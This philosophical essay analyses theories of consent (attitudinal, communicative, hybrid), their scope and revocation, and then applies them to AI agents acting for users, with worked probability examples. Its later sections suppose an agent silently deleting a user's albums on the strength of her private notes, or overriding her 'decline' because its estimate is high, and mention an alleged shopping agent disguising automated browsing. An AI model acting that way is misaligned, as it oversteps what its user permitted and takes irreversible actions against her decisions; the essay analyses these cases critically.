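Every account so far treats consent as a way of giving permission. Anderson thinks this view is mistaken about sex. A person who gives permission in this sense lets someone else do something with her body, as she might let him use her property. In practice, this often means that men ask and women decide how far things will go. The permission view also assumes that partners already know what they want and cannot tell what the other wants without a clear "yes" or "no". Anderson replies that people are often unsure of their desires,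 which can change during an encounter, and that even strangers can read a good deal from each other's expressions and movements.

She illustrates this with an example of Wertheimer's, in which a woman leaves her car on the street hoping that someone will steal it so that she can collect the insurance. Wertheimer thinks she has mentally consented to the theft, but the thief is still culpable, so he concludes that consent cannot be only a mental state. Anderson agrees that the case exposes a weakness in attitudinalism, but thinks it also exposes one in Wertheimer's own view. The example treats the woman's body as her car and her sexual partner as a thief she never meets. An attitudinalist could also reply that the woman only *hopes* for a theft, since if she gave the thief permission, there would be no theft to claim for.

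Anderson thinks a hybrid account is no better, because anyone who joins a mental state to a social act has already accepted that each makes sense without the other. She also rejects proposals to think of sex in terms of invitations or gifts, because a person who invites or gives still begins with a fixed boundary and lets someone cross it.

She argues that sexual consent is *feeling-with* one's partner, drawing on the word's Latin roots, *con-* ("with") and *sentire* ("to feel"). She develops this idea using phenomenology, a philosophical approach that starts from descriptions of lived experience. Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa shares her complaint about permission but would rather drop the notion of consent from sexual ethics than redefine it.

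Some experimental evidence supports the complaint. In *Agency, desire, and the conceptual representation of consent*, Garzón, Suárez and Hannikainen (2025) asked 1,232 participants what people convey when they express consent. Participants associated consent with being acted on by someone else and with accepting that action for the sake of something else, as a patient accepts treatment to get well. They judged this kind of acceptance inadequate as a standard for sex.

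This may show that good sex takes more than permission, but it does not show that permission is unimportant. Two people can fail to feel with each other during sex that both freely chose, without either violating the other's rights. A person can also say "yes" while feeling nothing but dread, which is hard to describe without distinguishing attitude from behaviour. Anderson accepts that the law has to decide what counts as sexual assault, but she objects to making legal questions the starting point for sexual ethics.

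### What non-philosophers think

Philosophers' intuitions about mixed cases conflict, so it would be useful to know what other people think. There does not seem to be an experiment in which participants judge whether the recipient had permission while internal assent and the signal vary separately.

Some studies distinguish consenting from wanting, but they do not test whether a private decision is enough for consent, because a person can want something without having decided to permit it. *Understanding How University Students Use Perceptions of Consent, Wantedness, and Pleasure* used 24 scenarios of two or three sentences each, half of them consensual, and also varied whether the sex was wanted and whether it was pleasurable. *The Effect of Passively Viewing a Consent Campaign Video on Attitudes* used 23 similar scenarios, 11 of them consensual.

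In a study of 50 potential jurors, *Although Her Words Said No, Her Actions Spoke Otherwise*, 45 thought that the complainant had not consented, but only 13 found the defendants guilty. Another 32 acquitted because they thought the defendants had reasonably believed that she consented. Most participants therefore separated consent from guilt, as attitudinalists do. However, they were applying a law that separates the two, and a hybrid theorist would also separate them. The participants also tended to think that many kinds of behaviour imply consent but that a person has to make refusal explicit.

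Other experiments examine when people consider consent valid. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that people are less likely to regard consent to sex, medical treatment or police entry as valid when the person giving it lacks the capacity to decide autonomously. The handbook chapter *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2025) discusses why people think some lies invalidate consent and others do not.

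### The two mixed cases compared

In the left-hand case below, the consent-giver has mentally assented, but the recipient goes ahead without any sign of it. In the right-hand case, she gives a clear signal without mentally assenting. The last two rows apply only to sex.

| Account | Assent, no signal | Signal, no assent |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudinalism | Permission, though the recipient may be to blame | No permission, unless she forfeited her claim by misleading him |
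| Strict communicationism | No permission | Permission |
| Bolinger's account | Depends on the core analysis | Permission, if she could easily have avoided a widely understood signal and he has no good evidence against it |
| Hybrid account | No permission | No permission |
| Pluralism | Permission only if he has other good evidence of her attitude | No permission, if acting against her attitude would wrong her |
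| Full and defective consent | Defective permission, which may leave him with a duty to apologise or make amends | No permission, unless she misled him on purpose |
| Two offences | Lesser offence | Graver offence, if he is culpable |
| Feeling-with | No direct verdict | No direct verdict |

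## How far a consent reaches and when it ends

Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) defines the scope of a consent as the range of acts it permits. Bromwich's review of the book, also titled *The Scope of Consent* (2023), gives the example of a borrowed car, which the borrower may use for errands but not enter in a demolition derby. People seldom state such limits, so accounts of consent also have to explain what sets them.

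Suppose Omar looks after Nora's house while she is away for a fortnight. She tells him, "Use anything you like." She means the food, the coffee and the piano, but not the wine, because she believes Omar doesn't drink. He does, and he finds two bottles of wine in the kitchen, one unmarked and one with a tag that reads "For Maya's wedding".

### Three rules of scope

- Intention: a consent covers the acts that the giver intends to permit.
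- Public meaning: it covers the acts that her words or gestures conventionally permit in that setting.
- Evidence: it covers the acts that the available evidence supports reading into her words.

All three rules allow Omar to make coffee. Under the first rule, Nora's consent covers neither bottle. Under the second, it arguably covers both, since "anything" makes no exception for wine and she didn't mention a wedding. Under the third, it covers the unmarked bottle but not the tagged one, because Omar can read the tag.

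Attitudinalists have good reason to adopt the intention rule. Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that controlling whether one consents has little value without also controlling what one consents to. The public-meaning rule suits strict communicationism better, since an exception that Nora keeps to herself isn't part of her outward act. Some communicationists would add that the recipient must correctly understand what the giver intends to permit. That rule excludes the wine, because Nora doesn't intend to permit it. A hybrid theorist has a similar reason to require both that Nora intends to include the wine and that her words cover it.

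Dougherty's main objection to the intention rule is that givers make mistakes. Woodard illustrates it with the owner of a summer home who tells a friend, "Please, bring your dog!" The owner is picturing a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. The friend still seems to have permission to bring it, even if the owner privately meant to exclude Labradors. A defender of the intention rule can reply that the friend has no permission but is not to blame. Omar would then violate Nora's right by opening the unmarked bottle, and would owe her a replacement, although he had every reason to think he could drink it.

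Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, defend a version of the public-meaning rule. They point out that consenting to an act is not consenting to every way of doing it. A householder who lets visitors in at the front door to inspect the windows has not agreed to let them return in the middle of the night. Convention sets this limit without anyone having to state it. Tilton and Ichikawa admit that they have no full theory of how convention does this. The rule also disadvantages people who don't know the local conventions, like Bolinger's newcomer at the auction.

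People can also set limits expressly, and Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes two ways of doing so. Nora might say that Omar can play the piano, but only before ten at night, in which case she permits some playing and not the rest. Or she might say that he can have the house if her flight isn't cancelled, a condition that affects whether she permits anything at all.

### What the giver must intend and understand

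In 2013 Dougherty defended a demanding form of the intention rule, which Tilton and Ichikawa set out. In his example, a woman wants to leave her dog in the flat of a friend who loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him that it is a Great Dane, he agrees, and she brings a Chihuahua. The breed is a dealbreaker for him, a feature that would have led him to refuse if he had known about it. Dougherty argued that the friend had not validly consented, and that the same holds for anyone whose partner deceives them about a dealbreaker for sex. He wanted each person to decide which features of sex matter, because he thought that philosophers who decided this for others would be imposing their own sexual morality.

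In *Intention and sexual consent*, Liberto (2017) denies that a person has to intend every feature of what she consents to. In a case of hers that Tilton and Ichikawa quote, a woman has sex knowing there is a small chance of pregnancy, and she becomes pregnant. She would have refused if she had known this would happen, but she consented to the gamble and so to the sex. Nobody deceived her, but Liberto argues that this doesn't save Dougherty's view, because his argument, if it works, also shows that ignorance of a dealbreaker invalidates consent.

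Liberto also suggests that people's intentions may not match the rights they hold. Nora might have turned Omar down if she had known how he votes. She has a right to decide who stays in her house, and she decided that Omar could. It is much less clear that she has a right that her guests share her politics. But Dougherty's worry about moralising then applies to defining rights, since somebody still has to say which features of an act a right covers.

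Tilton and Ichikawa answer that worry by looking at what the person agreed to, which includes any conditions she states and others that convention supplies. The man in the Chihuahua case validly consented, but to a different dog. Someone who agrees to sex with a condom has not agreed to sex without one. If her partner secretly removes it, he violates her consent even if she later finds that she doesn't mind. On the dealbreaker view, he does not violate it, because the condom was not a dealbreaker for her.

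Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that a person giving consent needs to understand only that she is giving it, how to give or refuse it, and what the other person is asking her to permit. The last of these requires both people to share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood and he agrees, thinking that she is an amateur artist who wants to sketch it, he has not consented to the needle. But someone who has never had sex can consent to it without knowing what it will feel like.

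In their hard case, Vincent agrees to a needle in his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines the thin kind that nurses use for blood samples, but the doctor's needle is far wider, and he would have refused if he had known. The doctor had offered to show him the equipment, and the form he signed describes the needle accurately.

Millum and Bromwich hold that a doctor and patient need not picture the same needle to understand each other. If a woman texts a friend that she is waiting outside in her car, she has communicated this even if he imagines a red Corvette and her car is a white Mini. Following the philosopher H. P. Grice, they hold that people convey more than their words literally mean because each assumes that the other is being cooperative. What two people have communicated is the overlap between what the speaker means to imply and what the hearer takes her to imply. In a clinic, "needle"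 implies a medical needle and rules out a gramophone needle. They therefore favour the view that Vincent understood what the doctor proposed, even though the size of the needle was a dealbreaker for him.

It can be hard to separate what a person intends from what his words mean. Dougherty recalls that as a young man he agreed to a biopsy and assured the staff that he knew what one was, but he expected an internal examination and didn't know that they would remove tissue. Ichikawa (2023), in *Review of Green Light Ethics, by Hallie Liberto*, reports Liberto's verdict that he did not consent, because the surgeons did something vastly different from what he meant to refer to. Ichikawa replies that a person can have thoughts about arthritis while being wrong about what it is, since experts help to settle what the word means. Likewise, Dougherty may have intended to permit a biopsy without knowing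 what a biopsy was. If so, the intention rule does not clearly place the operation outside his consent.

### Dougherty's rule and the faltering patient

Dougherty has since given up the dealbreaker view. In *The Scope of Consent*, he argues that consent is deliberate behaviour that expresses the giver's will about how the recipient acts, either by giving permission or by issuing a directive, such as a request or an invitation. Bromwich describes one of the book's cases, in which a wife wrongly believes that by marrying she gave up any right to refuse her husband sex. She tells him he doesn't need her permission and asks whether he would like to have sex. Dougherty thinks she consents, although she can't intend to release him from a duty she doesn't think he has. Millum and Bromwich's first condition implies that she doesn't consent.

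For Dougherty, consent matters because the recipient can appeal to it to justify his conduct to the giver. So its scope should depend on evidence that both of them have to take seriously. Applied to Nora and Omar, his Due Diligence Principle holds that her consent covers an act at a given time if and only if:

1. Nora consents at that time, or consented earlier and has not revoked her consent.
2. The available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her words to apply to this act.
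3. The evidence that Omar would have after making the checks he owes her also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence is reliable if both people must reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. It can come from conventions, from the conversation, or from what the recipient knows about the giver, and no source automatically outranks the others. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. Omar may therefore open the unmarked bottle without calling Nora, but he would need much better evidence to sell her piano.

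Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty's principle confuses having consent with having evidence of it. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether he means to agree to that procedure. She should check, and the natural explanation is that she doesn't yet know whether she has his consent. But on Dougherty's principle she can be confident that she doesn't have it, because the second condition fails. If she then learns more about how the patient speaks and how well he knows medical terms, and becomes sure that he did mean to agree, the principle implies that his consent now covers the biopsy, although he has done nothing in the meantime. On this view her investigation creates the permission, when it was meant to find out whether she already had it.

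Ichikawa prefers to see the duty to check as a separate, secondary duty, as Dougherty once did. If the patient meant to agree, his consent covered the biopsy all along. A doctor who went ahead without checking would treat him carelessly but would not assault him.

Dougherty could avoid the odd result by dropping the second condition and keeping the third. A proper check would reveal the same thing whether or not the doctor made one, so the patient's words would cover the biopsy from the start. But then a doctor who didn't check would also have permission, which the second condition is meant to prevent. Ichikawa's separate duty seems better, because it lets us say both that the patient got what he agreed to and that the doctor took an unjustified risk with him.

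Prejudice causes a further problem. Ichikawa imagines a licensed doctor who trained abroad and works where many patients dislike foreign-trained doctors. Unless she has evidence about each patient's attitude, the second condition may fail, and she would then be assaulting even a patient who had no such dislike. The 2013 view let a person's unspoken prejudice limit his consent, while on the new view the likelihood that he is prejudiced can limit it even if he isn't.

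Dougherty might answer that a patient can't reasonably expect doctors to treat local prejudice as evidence about him. That answer would depend largely on what counts as reasonable, and Bromwich complains that the principle doesn't explain this. On Dougherty's view, consent is deliberate, so nobody can consent by accident, yet people can easily permit more than they meant to. Woodard asks why people should control whether they consent if they don't control how much they permit. Dougherty admits that allowing accidental consent would make the theory more unified, but he resists because he doubts that anyone could justify sex by appealing to another person's negligent behaviour.

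### Changing one's mind

In the second week of her holiday, Nora remembers how fragile her piano is. On Wednesday she decides that Omar may no longer play it, but she doesn't tell him. On Friday she sends him an email, which he reads on Sunday. He has been playing every evening.

If consent is an attitude, Nora's consent ended on Wednesday, and Omar has wronged her every evening since, though he is not to blame. What ends consent depends on which attitude it is. If Nora consents by waiving her objection, as Alexander holds, merely wishing that Omar would leave the piano alone does not end her consent. She has to decide to hold him to his duty again. On Hurd's view, her consent ends once she no longer intends him to play.

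If consent is an outward act, it lasts until Nora expresses her withdrawal. An expression of displeasure may not be enough, because withdrawing consent means expressing an intention to put the other person under the duty again. Ichikawa notes that when a host yawns and says it is getting late, the host wants the guests to leave, but they don't become trespassers by lingering.

Communicationists can disagree about whether the recipient has to understand a withdrawal of consent for it to take effect. Dougherty thinks not. In one example, the chair of a university department ends meetings with new staff by saying, "I look forward to our next meeting," meaning to withdraw permission to stay in the office. Some colleagues have told a new researcher, as a prank, that it is customary to remain and admire the bookshelves. Dougherty holds that the researcher no longer has permission to stay. Ichikawa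 agrees that the recipient doesn't have to understand the withdrawal but doubts that anyone would normally use such a remark to withdraw consent.

This is hard to reconcile with Dougherty's reason for making scope depend on evidence. Between Friday and Sunday, everything Omar has seen suggests that he may play the piano, but the first condition of the Due Diligence Principle fails because Nora has revoked her consent. He can't discover this before he opens the email, just as he couldn't have read her mind on Wednesday. If recipients need to be able to find out what a consent covers, they presumably also need to be able to find out whether it still exists. The philosopher Richard Healey, whom Renzo quotes, holds that both parties must in principle be able to know whether someone has given or revoked consent.

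The hybrid definition does not settle what ends a consent. Hybrid theorists may require both the attitude and the signal to persist, so that losing either ends the consent. Nora's silent decision would then end it, and so would an insincere "stop" said only to please her sister. Alternatively, they may require both elements at the start but only the signal afterwards, so that Omar is permitted to keep playing until Nora says something. The first version fits better with the reason for requiring assent, which was to protect people from acts they have not really agreed to. But it leaves Omar as exposed to a silent change of mind as he is on the attitudinal view.

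| Account | Wednesday: she decides silently | Friday: she emails | Sunday: he reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudinalism | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| Communicationism, no uptake for withdrawal | Continues | Ended | Ended |
| Communicationism, uptake for withdrawal | Continues | Continues | Ended |
| Hybrid, both elements must persist | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| Hybrid, only the signal must persist (no uptake) | Continues | Ended | Ended |

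It seems fair to let Omar rely on what Nora told him about the piano, but sex is different. If a woman silently stops wanting to continue and decides not to allow it, many people will think her partner wrongs her by going on, even if he hasn't noticed. A communicationist who says she still consents has to explain this wrong in some other way. Dougherty's principle may help, because its second condition applies again at each moment. If she goes still or turns away, the evidence may no longer support reading her earlier "yes" as covering what her partner is doing now, even if she has not revoked it.

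As Ichikawa explains, Liberto argues in *Green Light Ethics* that Nora doesn't give up a right when she consents. On the usual view, she waives a right and recovers it when she withdraws. Liberto thinks Nora has a right that other people use her house only under her control, and that she keeps this right while Omar is there. If she sold him the piano, she would lose her right over it. This helps explain why people can take back consent but not a sale. It does not show that a silent change of mind is enough to withdraw consent, because Liberto thinks people exercise this control mainly by sending signals.

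### Past acts and misleading the recipient

On Renzo's account, a private decision can end consent, but not for past acts or while the giver is deliberately misleading the recipient. When Nora comes home, she can't retroactively withdraw her permission for Omar's first cup of coffee and so make it wrong, because he could then never be sure that he had respected her wishes.

This is a strong reason against retroactive withdrawal but a weaker one against retroactive consent. If Omar has drunk the wedding wine and Nora then says she doesn't mind, he loses nothing if her words also cancel the wrong. Renzo notes that some philosophers think retroactive consent can serve valuable purposes, and says the rest of his view would still hold if they were right. But Nora has little need for it here, since she can forgive Omar, which lets her drop her complaint while still holding that he wronged her.

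Suppose instead that Nora has decided that Omar may not play, but on Thursday she texts him, "Hope you're enjoying the piano!" On Renzo's view, she forfeits her claim, because Omar would otherwise have no fair opportunity to avoid wronging her.

However, Omar has no better opportunity if Nora sends no text. Renzo's point that attempts to communicate can also fail doesn't help much here, because a failed message is an accident, whereas Nora could have told Omar on Wednesday and didn't. If fairness to the recipient limits withdrawal when she lies, it also seems to count against letting her withdraw silently when she could easily have told him.

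## What an artificial agent would have to detect

Omar could work out for himself that Nora's offer covered the coffee. An artificial agent is a software system that plans and carries out actions for a person, using tools, accounts or devices. Its developers have to decide what it should treat as consent. The accounts of consent suggest different tests, and the right test also depends on who is consenting and to whom.

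### Three relations

Suppose Rosa tells an agent on her phone to "free up space". The agent might delete her old albums, remove pictures that her brother Teo added to a shared album, or move files to an online storage service and accept its terms. Each option involves a different relation:

- Permission from the user: Rosa permits the agent to delete albums that belong to her.
- Permission from a third party: Teo has to permit the removal of his pictures, and Rosa cannot do this for him.
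- Consent in the user's name: the agent accepts the storage service's terms for Rosa, who is its principal, meaning the person for whom it acts. She is the consent-giver, the service is the recipient, and the agent is a go-between.

An agent can have its user's permission and still lack someone else's. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent, Comet, improperly accessed customers' accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity (Rida, 2025, *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*). Even if those customers had told Comet to shop for them, that would not establish whether Amazon had permitted its access.

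Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, says that an agent posting a picture of its user with her friends needs the friends' consent too, and that, ideally, anyone whom an act harms or might harm should consent to it. This seems too broad. An agent that books the last table at a restaurant disappoints the next caller, but he had no right to the table and so has nothing to waive. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent governs an agent's effects on bystanders who have never dealt with it. On the usual theory, it is the consent of whoever holds the right at stake.

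Ownership is only a rough guide to whose consent an agent needs and whether it has to ask. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, describes a hospital cleaner who throws out a patient's empty takeaway boxes along with some of his get-well cards. Both belong to the patient, but clearing away the boxes is part of the cleaner's job, whereas removing the cards might need consent, and even asking about them might be inappropriate.

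An agent that consents in the user's name has to establish whether she has authorised it to. *Anumati* (2026), which proposes a formal consent model for agents, notes that under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person behind the agent even if she is unaware of the contract.

### Instructing and consenting

Rosa asked for space to be freed up rather than consenting to it. *Presupposition and Consent* (Ichikawa 2020) argues that talk of consent presupposes that someone else is trying to get the thing done. If Alice reads the paper because Ichikawa asks her to, she consents to reading it. If Bob asks to see the paper because the topic interests him, it is odd to say that he consented to reading it. It is just as odd to say that he didn't, since that suggests that someone forced him.

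On this view, Rosa neither consents nor fails to consent to her own idea. But most writers in the debate use "consent" for whatever cancels the duty, and an instruction can do that. Sarathy and colleagues give the example of a diner who tells a waiter, "Take my plate." She doesn't literally say he may take it, but telling him to take it would make no sense unless she was allowing it.

Ichikawa's distinction is still useful because it shows where an agent should look for consent. Rosa chose the goal, but the agent came up with the idea of deleting albums. Her instruction plausibly covers obvious means, such as clearing temporary files, but it is much less clear that it covers deleting ten years of photographs. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes a similar problem with a restaurant booking. The user asks for a table, and the agent gives her address to a restaurant. The booking fails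 and the agent moves on to another restaurant, but the first one still has her address.

If the agent proposes deleting the albums and Rosa clicks "approve", Ichikawa might hesitate to call this consent. Ichikawa doesn't count accepting an offer or a free invitation as consenting, and the agent is arguably offering Rosa a service. "Consent" fits better if the agent proposes moving her files to a storage plan that its developer sells, because then someone else, the developer, wants her to agree.

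This question of wording has little effect on rights. Ichikawa accepts that a customer who picks out a tattoo doesn't strictly consent to it, although she does consent to the liability waiver the parlour asks her to sign. But the artist would still wrong her by tattooing her without her permission, whether or not we call that permission consent.

An instruction also does more than permit an action. If Rosa tells the agent to delete the albums, it fails her by leaving them alone, but it wouldn't if she had only said that it may delete them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

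### Who receives the permission

Consent releases someone from a duty, but it is doubtful that today's software owes duties to anyone. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) explains that, in Hohfeld's scheme, one party has a privilege to do something when the other has no claim against its being done. If software cannot owe duties, nobody has a claim against it, so it trivially has this privilege already. Rosa's consent would then give the software no new privilege, and any duty her consent cancels must be one that somebody else owes.

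In slides for a talk on the 2022 paper, Singh similarly says that software only appears to receive a user's consent, and that the actual recipient is another party behind it. This party could be the developer that built the agent or the operator that runs it as a service. When the agent needs Teo's consent, the recipient could also be Rosa, since she sent the agent to do the job. But Rosa cannot receive her own consent, so for her own albums the recipient is most likely the operator, which controls what the agent does with her files.

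If Rosa runs the agent by herself, there may be no recipient of her consent. An unwanted deletion would then be more like a washing machine ruining a shirt. She might complain to the developer that the product was faulty, but not that someone had acted without her consent.

The agent could also be the recipient in a functional sense. Its "duty" would be a rule against deleting the albums, and Rosa's consent would switch the rule off. This is a convenient way to design software, but it doesn't show who wrongs Rosa if the rule fails. That requires some person or organisation to be answerable for what the agent does.

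Tadros's argument is harder to apply here because the operator owes the duty but the software selects the action. On his view, Rosa consents only if she intends to free the recipient's reasoning from a constraint. The operator's staff will never deliberate about her albums, so the only reasoning she could hope to affect is the agent's. If she thinks that software doesn't reason, she can't have that intention, so whether she consents would depend on her opinions about AI.

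Tadros could answer that the agent represents the operator, much as a nurse who takes a patient's consent represents the hospital. But his argument also assumes that people can affect the recipient's reasoning only by communicating. Rosa may be able to change what the agent treats as an option by altering a setting, just as she might unlock a door. Altering the setting is an outward act, but she may not be trying to communicate with anyone.

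If uptake requires someone at the operator to understand Rosa's click, then on views that require uptake she has not consented, and neither has anyone else whose online form only a computer processed. A defender of uptake could reply that the software's processing counts as the operator's understanding. But the agent would then have to represent correctly what she was permitting and act accordingly. Storing a record of her click wouldn't be enough if it went on to delete an album she had left unticked.

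Functional uptake of this kind would at least help Rosa hold the operator to account, since both could consult the record later. It would give her little shared understanding with anyone, but she mainly wants to control what happens to her albums. The usual autonomy-based picture of consent, which *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) calls the "Gate Opener", therefore suits her quite well.

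### A specification for each account

The operator has Rosa's permission under different conditions on each account, so the agent has to look for different things.

| Account | What the agent has to detect | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudinalism | That Rosa has waived her objection to this deletion | That she wants more space, or would agree if asked |
| Strict communicationism | An authentic, public and uncancelled signal that covers this deletion | A decision she has kept to herself |
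| Hybrid account | Her waiver and a signal that expresses it | Either one alone |

For an attitudinalist, the agent must estimate whether a person has waived a right, not what she prefers. Sarathy and colleagues likewise warn against equating consent with user preferences. They describe a diner who isn't thinking about her plate but wouldn't mind if the waiter took it. She hasn't waived anything, and neither has Rosa if she has forgotten that the albums exist. What Rosa liked or allowed in the past is at best indirect evidence of what she has decided now.

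The agent's estimate of the probability that Rosa has waived her objection bears only on culpability. If she hasn't waived it, deleting the albums wrongs her even if the estimate is 0.99. How high the estimate should be before the agent acts depends on what she stands to lose.

On the communicative account, an agent can ignore what Rosa privately thinks, but it has to check that her signal is authentic, public and uncancelled. The signal is authentic if it comes from Rosa, not from a child playing with her phone or from text on a web page that the agent mistakes for her instructions. It is public if users generally know what the button permits and can easily avoid pressing it, as Bolinger requires. It is uncancelled if she has not since said "wait" or withdrawn it.

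The agent also has to work out what the signal means. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish cues that grant consent from cues that deny it, revoke it, withhold it for now or make it conditional. A diner who says "not yet" to more wine is withholding consent for now, and one who will accept only a particular Malbec is setting a condition. What a signal permits also depends on the setting. A guest who holds out his arms when a restaurant's maître d' asks "May I?" is permitting the maître d' to take his coat, but not to search him.

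*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a system for web agents that comes close to a communicative specification. It instructs a language model to extract only the permissions that the user's task states explicitly, and to cite the user's exact words for each one. The system also predicts what an action would commit the user to, such as a subscription that might start because the agent left a box ticked. Under the rule that permissions must be explicit, "free up space" would not clearly authorise deleting albums, since Rosa never mentioned them. The rule stops an agent from inventing permissions, but it cannot show that Rosa meant what she said.

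On a hybrid account, Rosa's click is one of the two parts of her consent and also evidence of the other, her waiver. The agent therefore has to check the signal as a communicationist would and then judge how likely it is that she meant it.

Renzo's account of full consent also requires the recipient to be responding to signs of the giver's decision. For software, this suggests testing whether the agent would have left the albums alone if Rosa had clicked "decline". If the button isn't connected to anything, the agent fails the test, even if she was happy for the albums to go.

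### A click and a silent deletion

The numbers in this example are invented. Rosa has told the agent to free up space, and it proposes deleting albums more than five years old. Before she answers, it estimates a probability of 0.6 that she permits this. She would click "approve" with probability 0.95 if she does permit it and 0.3 if she doesn't, perhaps because she is in a hurry and hasn't read the message. She clicks "approve". By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new evidence, the probability that she permits the deletion is now:

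(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.57 / 0.69 ≈ 0.83

Suppose that the agent doesn't ask. Rosa has allowed it to read her private notes app, where it finds an entry saying she has decided to let it delete those albums. It estimates a 0.97 probability that she has waived her objection, and deletes the albums without telling her.

| Account | Probability of permission after the click | Probability of permission for the silent deletion | Better supported |
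|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudinalism | 0.83 | 0.97 | Silent deletion |
| Strict communicationism | 1, if the signal meets the conditions | 0 | Click |
| Hybrid account | 0.83 | 0 | Click |

For an attitudinalist, the agent has about a 17 per cent risk of violating Rosa's right if it deletes the albums after her click, and about a 3 per cent risk if it deletes them without asking. Many people would still prefer an agent that asks, and an attitudinalist can agree, because the 0.97 is the agent's own estimate and may be badly wrong. Asking also gives Rosa a chance to change her mind.

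The calculation also treats the click as evidence of an attitude Rosa already had. But the question might make her think about the albums for the first time, and she might decide only as she clicks. The 0.6 would then be the probability that she would permit the deletion if she considered it, not the probability that she had already permitted it. So even an attitudinalist has a reason to want agents to ask, since a question can prompt a new waiver.

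Refusals cause a problem for an agent that relies on its estimates. Suppose it reads the note, asks anyway, and Rosa clicks "decline". If the click rates are the same, the probability that she permits the deletion is 0.0485 / 0.0695, or about 0.70. The agent was so confident before it asked that, by the formula, her refusal is quite likely to be a slip. An agent that acted on any estimate above 0.65 would delete albums despite her refusal. An attitudinalist should reply that when Rosa declines, she normally decides to keep her objection, so the earlier estimate is out of date. On the other two accounts, she has given no permission, whatever the agent estimates.

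Strict communicationism has a different weakness because it ignores how often people click "approve" without meaning it. If 30 per cent of unwilling users press a button, a click is a poor guide to what a user has decided. If a clearer message cut that share to 4 per cent, the estimated probability that the user is willing, given a click, would rise to about 0.97, the same as for the note. Bolinger can allow for this because she holds that signals vary in strength. She could say that the original button is too weak a signal for a permanent deletion, and that the operator would have to check again.

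### What existing models adopt

Sarathy and colleagues propose an attitudinal theory of consent. Following American tort law, they define actual consent as subjective willingness and distinguish it from apparent consent, which the recipient reasonably but mistakenly believes the person has given. In one of their examples, a nurse touches a new patient to take her blood pressure, not knowing that the patient is averse to touch.

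The paper's suggestions for building robots are closer to communicationism. One option is a set of rules that link cues directly to behaviours. For example, if a diner pushes her plate away, the robot may take it. A robot that followed only such rules would need only the cue and would not estimate what the diner had decided. The paper offers this as a direction for research and does not report a working system.

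Singh describes consent as both mental and communicative. A purely mental account, Singh argues, does not explain how a private choice can give another party a power, while a purely communicative account does not explain mistakes in communicating. Singh's solution draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that any communication can be assessed by three standards:

- Objective: others can observe the consent, and nobody coerces the person giving it.
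- Subjective: the giver is mentally capable, is paying attention, and has the right beliefs and intentions.
- Practical: the rules of the setting allow the consent, and the recipient neither dominates nor misleads the giver.

Rosa's hurried click would meet the objective standard but not the subjective one, because she wasn't paying attention. Singh's proposal therefore resembles a hybrid account, although it combines the question of what consent is with the question of what makes it valid. The proposal is a research agenda and leaves open how software could tell whether a user was paying attention.

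Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, give a more detailed formal model. They represent each consent as a list of five items (G, R, N, g, t): the giver, the recipient, the norms they agree on, the recipient's stated goal, and the action. Applied to Rosa's albums, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent looks up who owns the albums and finds that Rosa does.
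2. It checks whether she has already authorised this deletion. If she has, it can go ahead.
3. If she hasn't, it tells her its goal, which is to free up space, and asks for her consent.
4. If they agree on terms, the consent becomes active and lifts the prohibition on deleting the albums. Otherwise the prohibition stays in place.

An active consent can end because it expires, because one side states that it is withdrawing, or because the parties have kept or broken the agreed norms, but not because one side silently changes its mind.

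Apeiron and colleagues say they follow the hybrid view, but they treat behaviour as both necessary and sufficient for consent, which is the communicative view. The five items confirm this, since none of them represents whether the giver has decided anything. The goal in the model is the recipient's, which may differ from the goal the recipient states. So the model would permit the deletion after Rosa's careless click and forbid it if she had only written her private note. They claim that their model helps identify insincere consent, but it is hard to see how it could detect a giver who clicks without meaning it.

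The model also requires a recipient who asks for consent to commit to its stated goal. For example, if Facebook obtains consent to scan a photo in order to suggest a name tag, and then scans it without suggesting one, it violates the consent. Ordinary permission doesn't require this. If Ben borrows Ann's car to catch a flight and misses it, he doesn't wrong her. The requirement makes consent more like a bargain, though it may be a sensible rule for companies that collect data.

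For simplicity, the model gives each resource a single owner. This fits Rosa's albums but not the one she shares with Teo. It also fits poorly with Apeiron and colleagues' main example, a real incident in which Facebook allegedly stored biometric data from faces in photos without consent. They treat the photo as belonging to the user who uploaded it, although it may show other people's faces. *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) lists shared resources and group photos as future work, along with a study comparing the model's results with what people expect.

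*JustAct* (2025), a framework for software agents that work across organisations, also relies on what the parties state. In its hospital example, the policy for processing patients' data accepts consent only from a source the hospital has declared trusted. This helps establish that the consent is authentic, but not that the patient was willing.

Apeiron and colleagues defend their behavioural requirement by arguing that if consent were only a mental act, nobody could verify that it existed. This is a good reason to build agents that act only on recorded signals. But it does not show that consent consists of those signals, and an attitudinalist could install the same software as a precaution against mistakes.

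## Whether a prediction of consent can replace it

An agent that has worked for someone for years may be able to predict how she would answer almost any request for permission. Acting on those predictions would save her many questions. But she may want something done, or be disposed to agree to it, without having decided to allow it, so it matters which of these the agent predicts.

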